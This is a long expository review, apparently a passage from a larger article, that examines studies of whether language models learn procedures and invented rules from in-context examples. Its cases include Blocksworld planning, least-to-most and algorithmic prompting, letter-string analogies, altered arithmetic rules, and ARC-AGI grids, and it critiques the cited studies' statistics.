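Qin and colleagues conclude that accuracy, not relevance, is the key factor, but the last row supports only the claim about accuracy. When the examples' answers were mostly correct, relevant examples beat random ones on MATH by 4.4 points, which suggests that errors had obscured a benefit of relevance on hard problems. On GSM8K, relevance still made no difference, perhaps because the model could already apply the methods.

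The correctness of the examples does not explain everything either. Random numbers in the relevant examples made every answer wrong but lowered the score by only about one point, while using GPT-4's answers raised it by four to seven. Some of that improvement may have come from better explanations.

The comparison also lacks a prompt with no examples. Yasunaga and colleagues had measured 75.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo on GSM8K with only the instruction to think step by step, close to the 75.3% with biology questions. The biology examples may therefore have had no effect on accuracy, while the flawed relevant ones reduced it. But scores from the two studies are hard to compare. The same technique, used with a model of the same name, scored 77.8% in one and 71.5% in the other, a larger gap than any of the differences in dispute on GSM8K. OpenAI updated the model over time, and the test samples differed.

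Both studies mainly used models from 2023, although Qin and colleagues found that relevant examples also did worst on GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, from 2024. There is little later evidence, and it is mixed. In *Enhancing Reasoning with Collaboration and Memory* (2025), analogical prompting generally beat ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on questions about coloured objects and on formal logic, but did worse on tracking objects that people swap. Reusing examples the model had written for earlier questions worked as well as writing new ones each time.

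*ReasonLab* (2026), a comparison of prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, reports that analogical prompting is the most sensitive to how a program extracts the answer. A response to an analogical prompt contains three extra problems with their own answers, and a poorly written program can extract one of those instead. This could distort any comparison with techniques that produce a single answer. It is less likely to explain why random mathematics problems beat relevant ones, since both kinds of response contain the same number of extra answers.

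## Tests on larger or differently built problems

A procedure does not depend on the size of the problem. A child who can add column by column, carrying where necessary, can add numbers with three digits or thirty, because every column takes the same step. A copied pattern covers only as many steps as its source. The baker and school problems contain no sentence to copy for a gardener's second field. Most experiments with altered examples kept the problems the same size, but other researchers demonstrate a method on small problems, then test the model on bigger ones or on ones with a different structure.

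As with the tulip problem, a model may solve a bigger problem with a procedure it learned in training, or fail it because of a single mistake in a long solution.

### Stacking blocks

Blocksworld is an old test problem in AI planning. The solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks on a table into another, moving one block at a time and only blocks with nothing on top. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) concentrated on a very easy version it calls table-to-stack, in which all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack in a given order. The solver leaves the bottom block where it is and stacks the others on it in order. The demonstrations had stacks of two and three blocks, and the 261 test problems had stacks of up to 20 blocks.

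The prompts ranged from general to narrow. The most general only added "Let's think step by step". Another showed plans for arbitrary arrangements and explained why the rules allowed each move. A third used the same arrangements but explained a method that solves any Blocksworld problem: put every block on the table, then build each tower from the bottom up. The stacking prompt explained only how to build a stack from blocks on the table. A narrower prompt covered only stacks in alphabetical order, and Stechly and colleagues tested it only on such stacks. The table gives the percentage of table-to-stack problems solved with the other prompts.

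| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| General examples, plans only | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| General examples, reasons why each move is allowed | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| General examples, method explained | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Table-to-stack examples, plans only | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
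| Table-to-stack examples, method explained | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that only the narrowest of these prompts comes near the 59.3%, and that models match patterns instead of learning general procedures. Their results contradict the first claim. GPT-4 scored 51.3% with the general method, which retains 86% of the gain from the stacking prompt, and the difference of 21 problems out of 261 could be due to chance. GPT-4-Turbo did almost as well with the general method as with the narrow one, and Claude 3 Opus did 13 points better with the general method.

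The prompts that worked explained how to choose the next move. The general prompt with reasons for each move hardly helped, perhaps because knowing that a move is legal does not help a solver decide whether to make it. The general method also transferred to problems that start with every block on the table, although its demonstrations all started with at least one block on top of another. This transfer is modest, because these table-to-stack problems need only the second half of the method.

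Stechly and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew, with every prompt they tested, while ordinary planning programs solved every problem.

### Slips in long solutions

Building a stack of n blocks takes 2(n − 1) moves, two for every block except the bottom one. If a model knows the procedure perfectly but makes each move correctly only with probability p, and never recovers from a mistake, its accuracy is

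A(n) = p^(2(n−1)).

| Chance that a move is correct | 3 blocks | 10 blocks | 20 blocks | Average over 3 to 20 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 83% | 68% | 81% |
| 97.4% | 90% | 62% | 37% | 60% |
| 95% | 81% | 40% | 14% | 39% |

GPT-4's 59.3% is therefore about what a model would score if it had learned the procedure and got 97.4% of its moves right, assuming the test problems were spread evenly over the sizes. The total cannot show whether this happened, but the way accuracy fell as blocks were added could. With a constant error rate per move, each added block would reduce accuracy by about 5% of its value, whereas a model that had learned to build only the demonstrated stacks would fail abruptly at four blocks. Stechly and colleagues describe a quick decline, which a model that had learned the procedure would show only if its error rate also rose with the number of blocks to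 keep track of.

They also had two models answer each problem five times and took the most common plan. For most problems, all five plans were different. A model with one wrong procedure would tend to repeat the same wrong plan, so the variety is more consistent with slips in carrying out a procedure, though a model with no procedure at all would also produce it.

Stechly and colleagues reject the slip account because of a separate test. They gave GPT-4-Turbo nested expressions such as 3 / (9 − (5 + 1)), with up to 29 operations and every intermediate result between 1 and 9. Only 118 single operations meet this condition, and GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got all of them right. The researchers argue that errors cannot accumulate if the model gets every single operation right, so it must have failed to learn the procedure.

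However, 118 correct answers do not prove an error rate of zero. A model with an error rate of 2.5% would get them all right one time in 20, and it would solve only 48% of problems with 29 steps. The real rate is probably lower, since the researchers repeated the test at several settings. A bigger weakness is that the test covers only single operations, while each step in a long solution also requires the model to find the innermost bracket and copy the rest of the expression correctly.

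The long problems were also hard without worked examples. On the nested expressions, GPT-4-Turbo scored 50.4% with worked examples and 56.1% with only the instruction "Let's think step by step". On a task of joining the last letters of up to 20 words, it scored 51.1% and 52.5%, respectively. The model apparently knew both procedures already, so its failures on long problems are weak evidence about whether it can learn from examples. Performance carried over well to long problems only on the task of tracking a coin through a series of flips. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on that task first dropped below 90% at 31 flips, but it scored 95.7% overall without examples, so this result is not evidence of learning either.

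### Breaking a problem into smaller ones

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) reports scores at each list length for the same letter task, which makes it possible to check the slip account. The study tested code-davinci-002 on 500 lists of each length tested, using prompts with two examples, whose lists had two and three words.

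| Words in the list | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain-of-thought examples | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Least-to-most prompting | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |

With chain-of-thought examples, accuracy fell to between 73% and 82% of its previous level each time the lists grew by two words. Slips would produce a fairly steady loss like this, and accuracy did not collapse just past three words. Raising the number of examples from two to eight improved accuracy on 12-word lists only from 31.8% to 38.4%.

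Least-to-most prompting reduces the work that the model has to do in one go:

1. The model splits the problem into a series of smaller ones. A list of three words becomes the first word, then the first two, then all three.
2. It solves the smaller problems in order. Each new prompt includes the earlier answers, so the model can start from "ke" for "think, machine" and add the "g" of "learning".

With this method, accuracy at each length was 92 to 97% of what it had been with two fewer words. Most of the remaining errors were dropped or doubled letters, not wrong last letters. For example, the model once added "w" to "dte" and still wrote "dte". The method prevented much of the decline without changing the rule, so the model had probably already learned the rule.

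The gain was larger on SCAN, a test of translating commands into sequences of actions, such as "look thrice after jump" into JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. On the hardest version, where the test sequences are longer than those in the training set, code-davinci-002 scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought examples and 99.7% with least-to-most prompting. The prompts used 14 examples of translation and eight of splitting commands, whereas specialised systems train on over 15,000 examples. The weaker text-davinci-002 rose from 0% to 76%.

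These scores overstate how much the model learned from the examples. The researchers chose the 14 translations to cover every part of the command language. They also let the model write repetition in shorthand, such as "LOOK" * 2, which a program later expanded, so the model could give short answers for long action sequences. Chain-of-thought prompts used the same shorthand and still failed, so the improvement came from splitting the commands. But people wrote the examples of splitting, and a procedure outside the model gave it the smaller problems one at a time.

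### Spelling out every step of an algorithm

In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) put the whole procedure in the prompt. They argue that ordinary worked examples fit too many possible rules. In 182 + 376, for example, only the tens column carries. That fits the real rule, which is to carry when a column adds up to more than 9, but it also fits carrying whenever one digit is odd and the other even, or always carrying from the second column.

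Their algorithmic prompts therefore write out each calculation, including how the carry follows from the sum. The examples also copy the remaining digits into every step, so the model always works on the last digit and doesn't have to count digits to find its place. The prompt contained three examples with answers of up to five digits, and the test problems had answers of up to 19 digits. The table gives code-davinci-002's accuracy at the longest lengths.

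| Task | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Odd or even count in a binary list | 20 items | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The multiplication prompts used two examples with answers of up to six digits, so seven digits is only a small extension. Addition is the strongest case, since 90.5% accuracy on 19 columns corresponds to about 99.5% per column. More addition examples did not help, which suggests that the detail in the examples mattered more than their number.

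To check that the model was following the steps in the prompt, the researchers put wrong digits into the demonstrated calculations. Errors in a minority of the steps did little harm, but errors in every step reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Wrong reasoning in the chocolate problem had done far less damage because the model could already solve such problems. It could not reliably add long numbers by itself, so it depended on the prompt.

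This is good evidence that a few examples can convey a procedure that works on larger problems. It is weaker evidence of understanding, because the prompt's design makes every step look alike, so a model could go from five-digit problems to 19-digit ones by repeatedly copying the form of one step. For this kind of problem, though, copying the step correctly is the same as applying the procedure.

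Examples of one procedure can also help with another. Accuracy on subtraction dropped when the researchers removed two addition examples and kept the four subtraction examples, and it recovered when they added two more subtraction examples. But putting the addition algorithm inside solutions to word problems made the model worse at reasoning about the problems. Having a second copy of the model do the additions raised accuracy on word problems with large numbers from 27.4% to 55.8%. Addition was then 98.4% accurate, but the model set up the solution correctly in 57.7% of cases, down from 70.6%.

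### Up to 100 examples of formal languages

Algorithmic prompts explain the rule in detail, but a model may also have to infer a rule from labelled cases. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks. Most of the tasks used strings of arbitrary symbols, so that the models could rely less on their knowledge of language. Eight asked for a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a path solves a maze, and the ninth asked for the balance left in a vending machine.

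The prompts had 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 examples, and accuracy rose by an average of about five points with each increase. The rise was steepest for prompts with examples and no instructions. On one maze task, accuracy with these prompts rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100, though part of the gain came from more answers being in a usable format. De Wynter also replaced the words of the instructions with random ones. Accuracy started low but, with enough examples, came close to that of the normal prompts, so the examples supplied information about the task.

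The table gives the highest average accuracy across the models and the best score among three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network). Because de Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the cases, a model using the right rule could be expected to score at most 95%.

| Task | Language models | Examples in the best prompt | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
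| Does a string contain "abcabb"? | 94% | 50 | 87% |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 80% | 100 | 95% |
| Does a series of operations give this stack of symbols? | 73% | 50 | 72% |
| Is one string the reverse of the other? | 61% | 100 | 72% |
| Does this path solve the maze? | 63% | 50 | – |
| What balance is left? | 16% | 5 | – |

The comparison favours the conventional methods, which trained on 2,000 cases. The models solved the substring task but scored 31 points lower on the maze task, although de Wynter puts both in the same class of difficulty, that of problems a machine can solve with no memory beyond its current state.

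De Wynter then drew test cases from distributions that differed more and more from that of the examples, for instance by changing the size of the mazes. Averaged over all prompts, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points from each of the five test sets to the next. It fell fastest with chain-of-thought prompts, by 1.4 points per set. With these prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.7 points per set, or about 11 points from the most similar set to the least similar. Changing the order of the examples, or giving only examples with the answer "no", did little harm.

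He concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. By his definition, a learner has learned a task if its error stays below a bound however the new cases are distributed. The models improved with examples, but they picked up patterns specific to those examples, which became less useful as the test cases changed. The definition is demanding, since standard learning theory usually assumes test cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Most of the measured losses were also small. The large differences between similar tasks support his conclusion better than the average loss from the shift does.

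The study excluded reasoning models. De Wynter expects them to do better but still to be uneven across tasks and sensitive to changes in distribution.

### Ordered numbers and longer proofs

*Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (Dutta, Ansari and Das, 2025) tested two relations between whole numbers, "less than" and "divides". The prompt stated general properties of the relation, such as transitivity (if a < b and b < c, then a < c). It then listed only the direct links, such as 1 < 2, 2 < 3 and so on up to 19 < 20. Each true-or-false question included at least one number up to 150 larger than any in the examples. Prompts contained up to 150 examples.

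For most models, performance levelled off or declined. On "less than", Llama 3 and Mathstral stopped improving at about 115 examples, while Gemma 2 and Qwen2-math got slightly worse. Writing the numbers in binary lowered scores further. On "divides", GPT-3.5-Turbo improved until about 40 examples and then stayed level. GPT-4o-mini lost accuracy as the numbers moved further beyond the examples.

Dutta and colleagues attribute the plateau to limits of in-context learning, but two features of their method weaken that explanation. First, by their formula, each point on the curves is the average of all results so far, which tends to flatten any curve. If accuracy jumped from 50% to 100% halfway along, this average would end at only about 75%. Second, the examples do not determine the answers. A list ending at 19 < 20 does not establish where 25 belongs unless the model recognises the symbols as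 ordinary numbers. A model that recognises them already knows the rule, as GPT-3.5-Turbo seemed to when it did very well on "less than" at every difficulty level.

Proofs can be hard because they take many steps or because the model must read a long text. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) separates the two, though it does not test demonstrations. At first, deeper proofs always came with longer texts, and length accounted for nearly all the loss of accuracy in a regression. When every depth used the same text, both mattered, with standardised effects of −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth. A test that uses short demonstrations and long problems therefore measures some difficulty with long texts as well as any failure to extend the method.

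Whether writing out the steps helps a model solve longer problems also depends on the structure of the proof. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on logical statements with proofs up to a fixed length and tested them on statements that need longer ones. Models that wrote out their reasoning generalised well when the problems were broad and shallow, but did worse than models that answered directly when the problems were narrow and deep. These models learned through changes to their weights, so the result may not hold for examples in a prompt.

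### Reasoning models on much larger problems

Small Blocksworld problems are now easy for reasoning models. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 problems with three to five blocks, but only 52.8% of the same problems disguised with misleading names. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged 97% across four planning tasks, including the disguised Blocksworld.

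Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested models on much larger problems, with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Of 45 Blocksworld problems, GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 3, GPT-5 solved 21 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34. The best of three conventional planners solved 29, within half an hour each. Across eight kinds of planning problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 and the best planner solved 234. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152.

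Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, used a design closer to the 2024 one. The prompt gave the rules and one solved example with four blocks, and the problems required the model to dig up to 220 blocks out of separate towers and stack them. Gemini 3 Pro solved problems with more than 100 such blocks. In an abstract version, which described the towers as a graph without mentioning blocks, it began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently after 150.

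The researchers' formula for the shortest plan gives roughly 750 moves for a problem with 100 target blocks. To solve half of such problems, a model would need to get about 99.9% of moves right, compared with the 97.4% that would explain GPT-4's score in 2024. A low error rate per move would also produce intermittent failure on large problems. The claims about efficient plans are less certain. Bohnet and colleagues write that successful plans for this series were always the shortest possible, but they also report that about 58% of problems were solved and only 21% were solved optimally.

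The strongest models therefore no longer decline beyond a handful of blocks, as models did in 2024, though they still fail at some larger size. Their success doesn't show that they learned the procedure from demonstrations. The two examples in Corrêa and colleagues' prompts came from other kinds of planning problem, so they could show how to write a plan but not how to stack blocks. In its reasoning traces, Gemini often used, without being told it, the method that the general prompt of 2024 had explained, which is to put every block on the table and rebuild from the bottom.

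## Tests with rules the model has not seen before

Unlike a method for stacking blocks, an invented rule such as the tripled leftovers can reach a model only through the prompt. Solving a problem with such a rule takes two steps. The model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations, then apply it to the new problem. If the prompt states the rule in words, only the second step remains, so comparing the two kinds of prompt gives a rough measure of the first:

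score from examples alone ≈ share of problems where the model infers the rule × score when the prompt states the rule.

A model that scores 80% with the rule stated and 40% from examples alone would have inferred the rule for about half of the problems. This estimate assumes that a model applies an inferred rule as well as a stated one, and that a wrong rule never gives the right answer, which is often untrue in arithmetic.

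### The dispute over letter puzzles

If a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed puzzles like this in the 1980s as a simple way to study analogy. The first pair of strings serves as one example that shows the answer but not the reasoning (k = 1), but researchers in this debate call the test zero-shot because the model sees no other solved puzzle.

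Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) and 57 undergraduates, and GPT-3 did better on average. It also beat the average of 40 undergraduates on digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with the last cell missing, although one student solved every problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3 without training on such tasks. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in a paper with the same title, repeated the study with the open model Mixtral-8x7B and found effects in the same direction on the digit matrices.

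GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 with a scrambled one, and both models scored lower. One puzzle in this debate uses an alphabet that begins x y l k w b f z t n and later contains the stretch q a h v g m. The prompt contains the whole alphabet and one demonstration, q a h v → q a h m, and the model must work out what k w b f changes to.

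1. Only the last letter of the demonstration changes, from v to m.
2. In the scrambled alphabet, m comes two places after v.
3. The rule is therefore to replace the last letter with the one two places later.
4. After f come z and then t, so the answer is k w b t.

Wrong answers can show which step failed.

| Answer | How a solver could reach it |
|---|---|
| k w b t | By moving two places on in the scrambled alphabet |
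| k w b m | By copying the m from the demonstration |
| k w b h | By moving two places on in the ordinary alphabet |
| k w b z | By moving one place instead of two |

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) compared about 260 people with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on letter-string analogy puzzles. The puzzles used the ordinary alphabet, 28 alphabets with between two and 20 letters out of place, and nine alphabets made of other symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people did about as well with any alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones and worst with symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these puzzles, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. When the new string also differed from the demonstration in some other way, such as running backwards, people solved 36% and GPT-3 33%.

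Webb and colleagues replied that the altered alphabets test counting as well as analogy. A solver that cannot tell that m is two places after v cannot infer the rule, however good it is at analogies. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2025) reports that GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time when asked how far apart two letters of the scrambled alphabet were. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the puzzles unaided, but did about as well as people when it could write and run code, which it used to look up the positions of letters without being told to. The code-running version scored 22.5% when instructed not to use code. Letting GPT-4 write out its reasoning helped less than code did.

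The test with code switched off is strong evidence that counting caused much of the difficulty, but GPT-4 still made many errors with code switched on. An earlier version of the reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, lists 20 errors in 60 puzzles with steps of one place (67% correct) and 30 in 60 with steps of two (50% correct). Nine of the errors came from the ten puzzles in which GPT-4 had to extend a string by a step of two. In those nine, it treated the step as one without using code to measure it.

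GPT-4 also failed all 20 puzzles about repairing a faulty sequence, but 16 of its answers followed a different rule that fitted the demonstration. In one sorting puzzle, for example, the demonstration turns x k l y w into x y l k w, and the new string is h r q a j. Sorting by the scrambled alphabet gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters explains the demonstration equally well but gives h a q r j. The demonstration therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 in the odds formula, so only the solver's prior can favour sorting. About four in ten of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's study also followed a valid alternative rule.

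Lewis and Mitchell also found a drop in GPT-4's accuracy that counting does not explain, because the problems contain no scrambled alphabet. They moved the missing cell of the digit matrices from the bottom right corner to a random position. People's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%, while GPT-4's fell from 81% to 48%, even though GPT-4 had correctly located the missing cell in all nine test cases. One possible reason is that a model can fill in a missing last cell by continuing the text, which is what language models learn to do, whereas an earlier cell also depends on the text after it.

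### Children, adults and newer models

In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) also tested about 40 children aged seven to nine, because adults may have had years of practice with puzzles. Everyone tried five puzzles in three versions, with Latin letters, Greek letters or an invented list of symbols. The researchers ran each model about as many times as there were people in a group. The table gives the percentage solved.

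| Group | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Every model did worse with unfamiliar symbols, but the children did not. In 5% to 21% of their answers, models also copied the changed letter literally. For example, given a b → a c and then g h, they answered g c instead of g i. Neither adults nor children did this.

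To check whether the models had a counting problem, Stevenson and colleagues asked them which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did poorly on this with the symbol list, which could explain its low score there. Claude 3.5 did about equally well on this test with all three alphabets but still lost 22 points on the puzzles, so being able to identify the next symbol was not enough for it to do so in an analogy.

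The models had to answer in at most ten tokens, which left no room for intermediate steps, while a child can pause and run a finger along the list. The test is therefore better evidence of how 2024 models answer immediately than of what models can do when they have time to reason.

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, used puzzles with meaningful words and more demonstrations. In one, a horse goes with four asterisks, an ant with six exclamation marks, a chicken with two exclamation marks and a dog with four asterisks, and the solver has to say what goes with a human. The answer is two asterisks, because the number of symbols is the number of legs and asterisks mark mammals. All the facts are familiar, but the solver can learn the rule connecting them to symbols only from the prompt.

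The study compared language models with 194 people, mostly students at Brown University. Claude 3 Opus did about as well as people on all four kinds of puzzle based on the meaning of words. GPT-4 matched or beat people when the rule involved only categories, such as whether something is a mammal, but fell well behind when the rule also involved numbers. This is consistent with the counting explanation.

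In one set of puzzles from Musker and colleagues, "square" might go with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, so "oval" should go with c c. Shuffling the rows did not affect people's scores but significantly lowered those of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Musker and colleagues also replaced the words with unrelated ones, such as "banana" and "fireplace", but the symbols alone still made the answer clear. People's scores fell by about 15 points, Claude 3's by about 50 and GPT-4's by about 60, although both models had solved most of the puzzles when there were no words. People realised that the unrelated words were useless and ignored them. Prompting Claude 3 to reason step by step helped little.

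Models have improved greatly since then. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (November 2026), Long, Xu and Parhi tested five models on Webb and colleagues' scrambled-alphabet puzzles. With steps of one place, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 99.2% and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 90.5%. With steps of two, they solved 97.3% and 85.3%, against 51.5% for the people in Webb and colleagues' study. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 was the weakest, at 58.7% and 29.5%, so at least one recent model still does worse than people with steps of two.

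GPT-5.4's score is too high for the counting problem to be a lasting limit of language models, though Long, Xu and Parhi do not say whether the models could run code. The puzzles have been public since 2023, so the newer models may have been trained on them. GPT-4 with code did just as well on a new scrambled alphabet as on the old one, so memorised answers are a less likely explanation for its score, but nobody repeated the check with the 2026 models. Repairing a sequence remained hard for several of those models. Qwen3.8-27B solved 63% of the two-step puzzles overall but only 3% of the repair puzzles. The scoring accepted only one answer to each puzzle, so some of the answers marked wrong may again follow another valid rule.

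### Arithmetic with changed rules

The letter puzzles use familiar rules, such as "take the next one", with unfamiliar material. The benchmark *MatheMagic* instead changes the meaning of simple calculations from GSM8K, such as 15 + 4 = 19. A program picks one of nine kinds of change, sets its details at random and generates solved examples that all follow the same altered rule. The models saw either the examples alone or the examples and a statement of the rule. Each score below is an average over five test sets of 405 problems.

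| Model | No examples | 8 | 64 | 512 | Rule stated, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.8 | 73.7 | 83.8 | 87.7 | 83.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.8 | 40.9 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 40.3 | 44.3 | 47.3 | 71.4 |

GPT-5 kept improving slowly after about 32 examples. It gained about four points between 64 and 512 examples, more than chance would usually produce with 2,025 problems. It did slightly better with 512 examples and no stated rule than with the rule and no examples. Qwen2.5-72B could apply most of the rules when it read them but had great difficulty finding them from examples, even with 512.

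Although no model can guess an invented rule without examples, the score in the first column is 19.8% because an altered rule sometimes gives the ordinary answer. For example, if plus and times swap meanings, 2 + 2 is still 4. When the rule was to rotate the digits of a number, the ordinary answer was right 65% of the time. A model that ignored the examples would therefore score about 20%.

When the researchers removed the problems that ordinary arithmetic also gets right, no model scored above 0.4% without examples. Qwen2.5-72B's score with 512 examples fell from 51.3% to 44.1%, while its score with the rule stated stayed at 81.7%, so the gap between inferring the rule and applying it grew from 30 points to nearly 38. The removed problems had contributed about 16 of the 51 points in its original score with examples. The researchers kept these problems in their main results because a model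 following the new rule also gets them right, and because removing them would let a model learn that the ordinary answer is never correct.

The formula for inferring and applying a rule shows that different rules are hard for different reasons. The next table gives Qwen2.5-72B's scores with 512 examples, with and without the rule stated. The last column divides the score without the rule by the score with it.

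| Changed rule | 123 + 10 becomes | Rule stated | Examples only | Estimated share inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the first number with the cosine of 60° (0.5) | 10.5 | 99.6 | 30.7 | 31% |
| Reverse the digits of each number and of the result | 223 | 85.3 | 24.9 | 29% |
| Write the result in another base, such as 8 | 205 | 43.6 | 36.0 | 83% |

The estimates are too high if the model reached some right answers by ordinary arithmetic. Even so, Qwen2.5-72B could easily add a number to 0.5 but rarely discovered from the examples that this was the rule. It struggled to convert numbers to another base even with instructions, so a low score on that rule is weak evidence that it failed to learn from the examples.

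### How many examples rule out the alternatives

The benchmark can mark an answer wrong even though it follows a different rule that also fits the examples. To find such answers, the *MatheMagic* researchers had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, turn the explanation behind each wrong answer into a short program. They counted an answer as valid if its program reproduced both that answer and every example in the prompt. In a manual check of 100 programs, 96 followed the stated reasoning.

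With one example, this correction raised GPT-5's score by as much as 59 points, because GPT-5 had usually found a rule that fitted but was not the one the researchers had in mind. Most of this ambiguity was gone at eight examples, and from 16 onwards the correction made almost no difference. These results directly measure how quickly examples rule out alternative rules, which the odds formula only predicts. Few alternatives were left to exclude after 16 examples, so Qwen2.5-72B's gain from 64 to 512 examples must have come from making better use of evidence that was already nearly decisive.

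A second experiment suggests why the model used that evidence so poorly. The researchers compared problems in which the usual signs had swapped meanings with problems in which a capital letter replaced each sign, as in 5 A 4. With eight examples, Qwen2.5-72B scored 28.8% on the swapped signs and 96.4% on the letters. With 512 examples, it scored 44.5% and 99.6%. Both tasks only require the model to work out which familiar operation each mark stands for, so the difference comes from what it learned in training, which gave it overwhelming evidence that + means addition and none about what A means as an operator.

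The models did not simply treat the strange examples as mistakes. With 64 examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B used ordinary arithmetic on 14.5% of the problems when the examples all followed the same rule, and on 44.5% when each example followed a different rule.

The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on thousands of eight-example prompts to try to teach it to infer rules. When they trained it on eight of the rules and tested it on the ninth, it usually improved little or got worse. On swapped digits, its accuracy fell by 25.5 points. The exception was the rule that makes every result negative, where its accuracy rose by 31.3 points. The model had largely learned the specific rules it was trained on, though a larger model with more varied training might do better.

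### Grids of coloured squares

The best-known tests of inferring new rules are ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, created by the AI researcher François Chollet. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, an input and an output, but not the rule that connects them, and the solver has to produce the output for a new input. The following simplified task is made up for illustration, with digits for colours, 0 for an empty square and a slash between rows.

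| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 2 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 0 | 2 0 0 2 / 0 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 3 |
| Second demonstration | 0 4 0 0 / 1 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 0 | 0 4 4 0 / 1 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 0 |
| New problem | 8 5 0 0 0 0 / 0 0 1 0 0 0 | ? |

The first demonstration fits "copy the first column into the last". The second rules this out, because the 4 starts in the second column and reappears in the third. "Reflect the left half onto the right" fits both demonstrations, and so does "copy column one into column four and column two into column three". These two rules give different results only on the new, wider grid, where reflection gives 8 5 0 0 5 8 / 0 0 1 1 0 0. The other rule gives 8 5 5 8 0 0 in the first row and does not cover the 1 in the third column. People tend to see the reflection at once. A solver without a preference for simple spatial ideas would need a third demonstration.

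In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 solved 3% of the tasks. Later scores come from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests (ARC Prize, 2025; ARC Prize, *Results*). The score for the best 2026 competition entry comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | Best entry in the annual competition | 24% |
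| December 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best entry in the annual competition | 91.25% |

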